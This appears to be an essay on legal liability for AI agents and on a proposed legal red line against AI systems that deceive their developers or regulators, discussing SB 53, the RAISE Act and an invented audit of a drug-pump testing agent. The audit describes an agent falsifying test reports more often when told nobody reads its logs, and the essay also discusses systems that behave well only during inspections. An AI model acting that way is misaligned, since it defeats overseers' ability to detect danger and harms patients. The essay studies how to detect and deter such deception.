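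Weil's main argument is that courts consider too narrow a question in negligence cases. When the driver of a large car hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether his trip was worth the danger or whether he should have bought a smaller car. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies similarly, asking whether they used established safety methods but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all. Strict liability gives a company a reason to consider that too, since it would have to pay for any wrong the system did. It also does not require legislators to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is. And it protects bystanders, who cannot take their business elsewhere as dissatisfied users can.

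Weil wrote in July 2026 that the Hugging Face attack showed why strict liability was needed, because OpenAI's precautions "were not obviously careless" and had still failed. It is now a weaker example, because a court might well find OpenAI negligent given the mistakes it admitted in August. The attack still supports his point that the developer holds the evidence, since Hugging Face could not tell on its own whose agents had attacked it.

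In its April letter, sent before the attack, TechNet argued that strict liability is for inherently dangerous activities and would remove developers' incentive to invest in safety, since they would have to pay however careful they were. The second claim is mistaken, because a careful developer's systems injure fewer people and so it pays less. TechNet has a better argument about open-source models, which anyone can download and change. A researcher who published a model might be liable years later for what it did after a stranger modified it, if the stranger was not negligent. The bill's 2025 version would have spared most researchers because it covered only very expensive models.

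The Rhode Island Business Coalition argued that each party should be responsible for the step it controls, and that the businesses that use AI are often best placed to monitor it. The bill partly follows this principle, since the developer is not strictly liable if the business was careless in monitoring its agent. If the business was careful and the harm happened anyway, the developer had more control over the cause than anyone else.

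Strict liability does little if the developer cannot pay. Weil therefore proposes compulsory insurance that would start when a company begins using a system internally, or even earlier. Insurers may refuse to cover the largest risks. For those, he suggests that courts award punitive damages after smaller incidents, in proportion to the disaster that might have happened. A company could then owe far more than the damage it had done, which would be hard to justify to one that had taken every reasonable precaution.

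### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the same worry as Rhode Island's legislators. If liability depends on intention and AI programs have none, people could escape liability by using them. Ayres and Balkin would mostly solve this by requiring only that the people who design, maintain and use an AI program act reasonably, even where the law requires a human to have acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose.

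Ayres and Balkin justify this by arguing that the law considers a person's actual state of mind largely to protect freedom. In American law, a newspaper that makes a false statement about a politician is liable only if it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because a stricter rule would frighten people away from public debate. An AI program has no political liberty and can't be frightened into silence, so they see no reason to extend that rule to it.

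Defamation, which Rhode Island's bill leaves out, is one of their main examples. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes and it invents some. They would compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. Instead of asking whether it lied, they would ask whether its designers had chosen training material carefully, tested the model, filtered harmful statements and warned users. A user who published the invented crimes would also be liable if she should have checked them.

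Ayres and Balkin's approach is closer to the bill's than the title of their essay suggests. They would also have the law ascribe intentions to AI programs "where necessary", by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. And they hold that nobody should owe less care because an AI did the work instead of a person. But if the developer had designed and tested the agent with reasonable care, the nurse in Warwick would probably bear the loss under Ayres and Balkin's usual standard, whereas the developer would probably have to pay under Rhode Island's bill.

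Other scholars also separate the question of intent from the question of who pays. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They argue that attributing the conduct to others in this way serves the practical purposes of legal personhood without granting it to the AI.

### A malfunction as evidence of carelessness

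Ramakrishnan writes that an AI agent that can pursue ends in the service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious, so he does not share TechNet's doubts about intent. It therefore seems straightforward to him to treat an agent that hires a hitman as having committed an intentional tort. He finds it much harder to say when an AI has been negligent, because this requires comparing it with a human. If nearly all doctors use the same program to diagnose an illness, comparing the program's errors with theirs means comparing it with itself. A general assistant that runs a house and burns it down may have no human equivalent. TechNet makes the same complaint about the human standard of care in the bill's first defence.

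He would keep negligence as the main rule but reform it in two ways. First, developers would owe a duty to guard against financial and emotional harm when their models behave much as a human wrongdoer would. The developer of the thieving agent would then no longer escape liability as the owner of the parrot does. Second, when a model did something close to an intentional tort or a crime, its apparent intent would count as evidence that the developer had been careless, and the victim could take her case to a jury without any other evidence of it.

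Under Ramakrishnan's reforms, the nurse could get to a jury, but the developer would not have to pay her if it convinced the jury that it had been careful. He accepts this because AI also benefits people who never pay the developer, and a developer that bore every cost but collected only some of the benefits might give up useful work. Weil thinks this fear is exaggerated because a technology as valuable as AI promises to be will attract investment even if developers have to pay for the harm it does. Even a careful company is better placed to bear the loss than a nurse who only opened an email, because it can insure itself and spread the cost over its customers.

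Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody yet understands well. Rhode Island's bill would partly avoid this, because a developer gains nothing from ignorance if its own care is irrelevant to its liability. The developer would also need the agent's records to disprove the presumption about the agent's state of mind, though those records could also prove what the agent did. OpenAI published its August account before anyone had sued it, and a company that expected to pay for all its agents' wrongs might publish less. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law also needs rules that apply before anyone is hurt, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers look for such risks.

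## A red line against AI systems that deceive their developers or overseers

Rhode Island's bill would make a developer pay after its system has hurt someone. A red line instead forbids some conduct or capability outright, whether or not anyone has been harmed. In 2024 a group of scientists proposed one against AI systems that mislead the people who build or check them. Developers and regulators can stop a dangerous system only if they know it is dangerous, so a system that could mislead them would weaken most other safeguards.

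### What the existing texts say

The scientists were taking part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together experts from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which contains five red lines. Four concern systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help to design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks. The fifth, on deception, says that no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four.

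This wording does not mention intent, so a system would cross the line if it could regularly create the false impression, whatever its internal workings. The line is also limited to false impressions about a system's own dangers, so an agent that falsified a drug pump's safety test would not cross it.

The statement is not binding. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. They wanted governments to register the largest models and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs.

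The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 300 prominent figures have signed since September 2025, is not binding either. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The signatories mention that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, but the organisers endorse no particular line, and none of their examples covers deceiving a developer or a regulator. The examples include bans on systems that make users believe they are talking to a human and on developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

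Two American laws address AI models that deceive their developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires companies that train the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will, in one of several listed ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.

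SB 53's three other kinds of critical incident all require actual harm, so deception is the only kind that a developer has to report before anyone is hurt. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), legislators responded to opponents' objections by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm. A developer doesn't break the law by being deceived by its model, but it does if it discovers the deception and doesn't report it.

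New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same words about deception. Under both laws, one way a model can create a catastrophic risk is by acting, without meaningful human oversight, in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This is as-if attribution, but it does less than the presumption in Rhode Island's bill. It only helps define the dangers that developers have to assess and report, and doesn't make anyone guilty of theft or give victims a claim.

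The clause was once part of a prohibition. An earlier version from the New York Legislature barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk that the model's conduct would kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do $1 billion of damage. The ban covered conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had committed it. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, reduced the fines and replaced much of the text with text from California's law.

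The amending bill, as introduced in January 2026, also lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. "Factor" is broad enough that a developer might try to name its own model. California's AB 316 would bar the developer from arguing that the model caused the harm by itself, but New York courts would have to decide whether to allow that argument.

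| Text | Whom it binds | What happens if a model deceives its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Nobody | Nothing, unless governments adopt the proposal |
| Global Call, 2025 | Nobody | Nothing, and no proposed line covers it |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The developer must report serious cases within 15 days. If its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it can pay up to $1 million for failing to do so |
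| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The developer must report serious cases within 72 hours. If its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it can pay up to $1 million for a first failure and $3 million for later ones |

### Two hundred audited runs

None of these texts sets out how to tell whether a system has deceived anyone. In an invented example, auditors run the agent that tests drug pumps 200 times. In every run a pump fails its pressure test, and the agent has to write a report. In 100 runs, chosen at random, the auditors tell the agent that nobody reads its logs. In the other 100 they tell it that an engineer reads all of them. The auditors in fact read every log, and they count a report as false if it passes the pump although the agent's own log records a failure. They find 12 false reports in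 the runs where the agent was told nobody reads its logs and 1 in the other runs.

If the remark about the logs had no effect, chance alone would split the 13 false reports as unevenly as 12 to 1 in only about one audit in 400. The remark therefore almost certainly changed what the agent did, and the results are consistent with an increase of about 4 to 19 percentage points in the rate of false reports.

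The agent's reports are good evidence of functional deception because they contradicted its own records, and did so more often when the agent had reason to think that nobody would notice. An agent that misread results now and then would make errors at the same rate whether or not anyone was likely to notice, as a faulty pressure gauge does.

Error is not ruled out. An agent that has read that nobody checks its logs may check its own work less thoroughly and so misread more results. The auditors could test this by adding pumps that pass. A careless agent should sometimes report those as failures, so if the agent's only mistakes are false passes, those mistakes need another explanation. The auditors could also read what the agent wrote to itself just before the report. If it noted the failure and then wrote "passed", carelessness would be a poor explanation.

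It is harder to tell a lie from a habit learned in training. Suppose the developer's training exercises rewarded each pass, and a checker compared the reports with the logs only in exercises whose instructions mentioned a check. The agent could have learned to write "passed" whenever the instructions didn't mention a check, without anything people would normally call a plan. The audit can't settle whether this counts as literally intending to deceive.

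A habit of reporting falsely when nobody checks supports the functional claim as well as a plan does, but the difference affects what the developer should expect next. A habit that depends on one phrase in the instructions may disappear when auditors reword them, while an agent that can work out for itself whether anyone is watching will also misreport in situations the auditors never thought of. Auditors could test for this ability by letting the agent discover from the files it handles that nobody has opened its logs.

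The audit also doesn't show how often the agent would misreport in real work. The agent may have suspected a test and behaved better than usual, or it may have taken the remark about unread logs as a hint that accuracy didn't matter. The single false report in the group with supposedly checked logs is little reassurance, because an agent that lied only when it was safe would produce the same result as one that was honest whenever people paid attention.

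### Three ways to write the ban

The World Economic Forum (2025) suggested that a red line should forbid something clear and measurable, that breaking it should be obviously unacceptable, and that it should apply consistently in every place and context. Take three possible drafts:

- The intent draft: "No AI system may intend to deceive."
- The bare ban: "No developer may operate a system that meets the behavioural test."
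- The full draft, which adds duties to test systems, to report a positive result and to halt the system, and a clause under which a finding about the system excuses no one.

The behavioural test has to be in the law or in rules made under it. It might apply to any system whose reports contradict its own records at least 5 percentage points more often when it has reason to think that nobody will check them, over at least 100 runs of each kind. The pump agent, with a difference of 11 points, meets this test. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but the minimum number of runs is essential. An agent that misreports 12% of the time has a 28% chance of making no false reports in ten runs, so a developer could often avoid the red line by testing very little.

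The intent draft forbids what people find wrong about deception and does not cover honest mistakes. But the auditors could not show that the pump agent broke the rule, because their results fit a learned habit about as well as an intention. Even if they could, the rule applies to the agent, which can't pay a fine. The developer could agree that the agent had broken the law but argue that the developer was not the agent. It could make this argument without the exclusion assumption, because the draft itself charges the machine.

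A defender could reply that laws are often worded this way. Everyone understands that a sign forbidding vehicles over three tonnes is addressed to drivers, and the Beijing statement also begins its lines with "No AI system should". This is a fair reply about the grammar, which a sentence naming the developer would fix, but the problem of proof would remain. Legislators could borrow Rhode Island's presumption, but they would then be using a behavioural test, and a vaguer one, because each court would have to imagine a person in the agent's place.

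The bare ban is much clearer, and the law already has something like it. American emissions rules forbid "defeat devices", defined by their effect on a car's emission controls in normal driving. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official tests and reduced pollution properly only during them. When the authorities discovered this in 2015, they did not have to decide whether a car could deceive anyone. The company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

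Read literally, though, the bare ban would make the audit in the example illegal, even if the developer ran it, because the audit involved operating the forbidden system 200 times. The draft also uses the word "operate", so a developer that had sold the agent to the pump maker could argue that the pump maker was operating it. Adding "or supply" would fix that.

Under the full draft, the duty to test has to come with permission to run the system for testing. SB 53 similarly does not count deception during a test designed to provoke it as a reportable incident. The clause that excuses no one is modelled on AB 316, but it would cover fines and regulators' orders as well as lawsuits, and it would apply equally to deployers and developers. The table shows the result under each draft if the developer operates the agent itself.

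| What the developer did | Intent draft | Bare ban | Full draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the audit, halted the agent and reported at once | The agent is in breach, if anyone can prove intent | The developer is in breach because it ran the agent | Nobody is in breach |
| Tested carefully, but the agent behaved well in the tests | The agent is in breach, if anyone can prove intent | The developer is in breach | The developer is in breach, but pays no fine if it halts and reports as soon as it learns |
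| Trained the agent to lie when nobody checks | Perhaps nobody is in breach, because the intent was the developer's | The developer is in breach | The developer is in breach and faces the highest penalty |
| Never tested | Nobody can tell | The developer is in breach, but nobody can tell | The developer is in breach of the duty to test |

### Deceived, dishonest and incurious developers

A developer has the strongest case for leniency if it tested properly and was deceived, for example by an agent that recognised the tests, reported every failure in them, and began to misreport only once deployed. The clause that excuses no one would stop the developer from denying responsibility because the agent lied, but it should still let the developer show how it tested. AB 316 makes the same distinction. The full draft would therefore still require the developer to halt the agent and report, and patients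 could still sue, but there would be no reason to fine the developer.

The tests are useful only if they don't rely on the system's reports about itself. For the pump agent, a good test would compare its reports with readings that the pressure gauge stores where the agent can't change them.

The behavioural test can miss deception that a developer ordered, even though the developer is easy to blame. If the developer trained the agent to misreport only when nobody was checking, the test would catch it, as it would have caught Volkswagen's software. But if the developer trained the agent to report a pass every time, the agent would misreport in 100 of 100 runs whether its logs were read or not. The difference would be zero, so the test would not catch it. The full draft needs a separate sentence that forbids anyone to instruct or train a system to mislead an overseer, whatever the misreporting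 rates. It would also need an exception for researchers who build deceptive systems in closed test environments to learn how to detect them.

This developer might benefit most from the intent draft. A court that agreed with Hilbert about machines and intentions would find that the agent intended nothing. Prosecutors could still charge the developer with fraud, but the red line would have added nothing to the law.

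A separate duty to test is needed because some developers never check whether their agents deceive them. Under the ban alone, such a developer's agent may be breaking the law every day without leaving evidence a regulator could find. Under the full draft, the regulator only has to ask for the test records. If there are none, the developer is in breach, and nobody has to prove what the agent would have done.

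### Punishing what people find

A ban on a system's behaviour gives its developer a reason not to investigate. Suppose the fine for operating a deceptive system is $1 million and an outsider would expose the deception one time in ten. A developer that suspects a problem and does nothing pays $100,000 on average. If it tests the system, confirms the problem and reports it, it pays $1 million.

The full draft should reverse this by charging a developer nothing if it reports promptly and halts the system, and $1 million if it did not test. American aviation has long had a similar arrangement. Pilots who report a violation within ten days to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or accident.

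SB 53 avoids the problem because it does not penalise deception, and it does not require developers to report results from tests designed to provoke it. The pump audit would probably be exempt for that reason, and it also involved no catastrophic risk. The weakness of SB 53 is that it does little to make developers look for deception. A large developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it does not follow the framework, but it writes the framework itself. According to the committee's analysis, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. Legislators had also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. An Illinois law with independent audits takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

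California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer discovers it, while New York's 72-hour deadline can also run from when the developer learns facts that would justify a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. In New York, staff who have read transcripts of a model hiding its actions therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off deciding what the transcripts mean. But a developer that hasn't collected any transcripts has no such facts, so even New York's stricter deadline needs to be paired with a duty to test.

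Protecting developers who report promptly could itself become a liability shield. A developer might report the same fault every month and keep selling the agent, or file a report and then treat the patients' claims as settled. The protection should cover only the fine for the reported behaviour, and only while the system stays switched off or the developer fixes it. It should never cover a deception that the developer ordered, and patients should keep their right to sue.

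Injured patients also need evidence, but California exempts reports of critical incidents from public-records requests. The exemption makes companies more willing to file reports but leaves an injured patient unaware that one exists. A reasonable compromise would keep the report confidential but let courts order the developer to hand over the underlying test records, as they can in other lawsuits. Otherwise a developer could keep its worst findings from victims by reporting them.

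Employees can expose developers that neither test nor report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they disclose certain serious dangers or violations, but legislators removed contractors from its coverage. New York's attorney general created a unit in November 2026 to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, and her office has encouraged AI workers to come forward, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

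### A government that was deceived too

An international red line would bind states, and a state could say that the model had deceived it too. The Beijing statement allows for this, since it lists regulators among those a system might mislead. Suppose two countries agree to ban deceptive systems. Inspectors in one of them test a private company's model, find nothing wrong and approve it. A year later, researchers abroad show that the model had behaved well only during inspections.

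Whether the first country has broken the agreement depends on what it promised. If it accepted a duty of result, promising that no such system would operate on its territory, it is in breach however good its inspections were. If it accepted a duty of care, promising to take reasonable steps, it is in breach only if the inspections were poor. International law contains both kinds of promise. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the duty to prevent genocide requires states to do what they reasonably can, and that they do not break it merely because genocide happens.

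A duty of result would stop governments from using a model's behaviour as an excuse, but it would also give them the same reason as developers to avoid looking for deception, and no higher regulator could demand their test records. Other countries would also struggle to prove how a secret model behaves, but could more easily check whether inspections had taken place. The Global Call's organisers suggest an international body for technical verification, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body could examine how a country tests its systems even if the country did not let it examine every system.

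Under a duty of care, a government could adopt weak tests and truthfully report that its companies had passed them. The agreement would therefore have to specify the tests, including the number of runs, the measures that keep a system from recognising an inspection, and the evidence that the system must not be able to alter. It would also need a rule that once another country or the inspection body has presented good evidence against a model, a government that lets it keep running could no longer claim that the model deceived it. The warning should cover every copy of the model.

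The strongest arrangement would combine the two duties. Governments would have to guarantee the result for systems they run themselves, such as those of their armies and intelligence services, and take reasonable care over systems that private companies run. States are responsible for people in much the same way. They answer for what their soldiers do, but usually answer for private citizens only if they failed to take reasonable steps to stop them. The arrangement also fits the principle states accepted in the 2019 weapons talks that accountability cannot pass to machines.

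SB 53 would be a poor model for a treaty, because its exceptions would leave out the systems whose deceptions could start a war. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. California had little choice about these exceptions, because a state can't regulate the federal government.

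### What the developer's knowledge should change

Under the full draft, a developer breaks the ban even if it did not know what its system was doing, and its knowledge affects only the penalty. The main argument for this is that requiring knowledge can reward ignorance, as the Singapore court's rule could. Regulators would also find it hard to order a developer to halt a system if they first had to prove what the developer knew.

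One could object that the ban treats a careful developer as a lawbreaker. This is a weak objection to an order to halt and repair, since a recall of cars with faulty brakes doesn't imply that the carmaker was careless. It is a much stronger objection to a criminal conviction, which condemns the person convicted. The developer's knowledge should therefore affect only the size of the penalty under the civil ban, but it should also decide whether anyone has committed a crime. A careful developer that reported the problem promptly would pay nothing, one that should have found it would pay a fine, and one that found it and carried on would pay the maximum. The managers who decided to carry on, or who ordered the deception, could face prosecution as individuals.

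A deceived developer may also pass the falsehood on, for example by publishing a safety report based on results that its agent made up. The earlier version of the RAISE Act forbade only knowingly false or misleading statements, so the developer could have repeated the agent's claims without checking them. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a false statement about catastrophic risk is a violation unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had seen results like those of the pump audit would struggle to show that trusting the agent's reports was reasonable.

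Adjusting the penalty to what the developer knew works only if the maximum is high enough to allow meaningful differences. California's maximum is $1 million per violation and applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that size would barely notice whether a court had fined it for carelessness or for lying. An order to take the system out of service would cost it far more and would also protect future patients.
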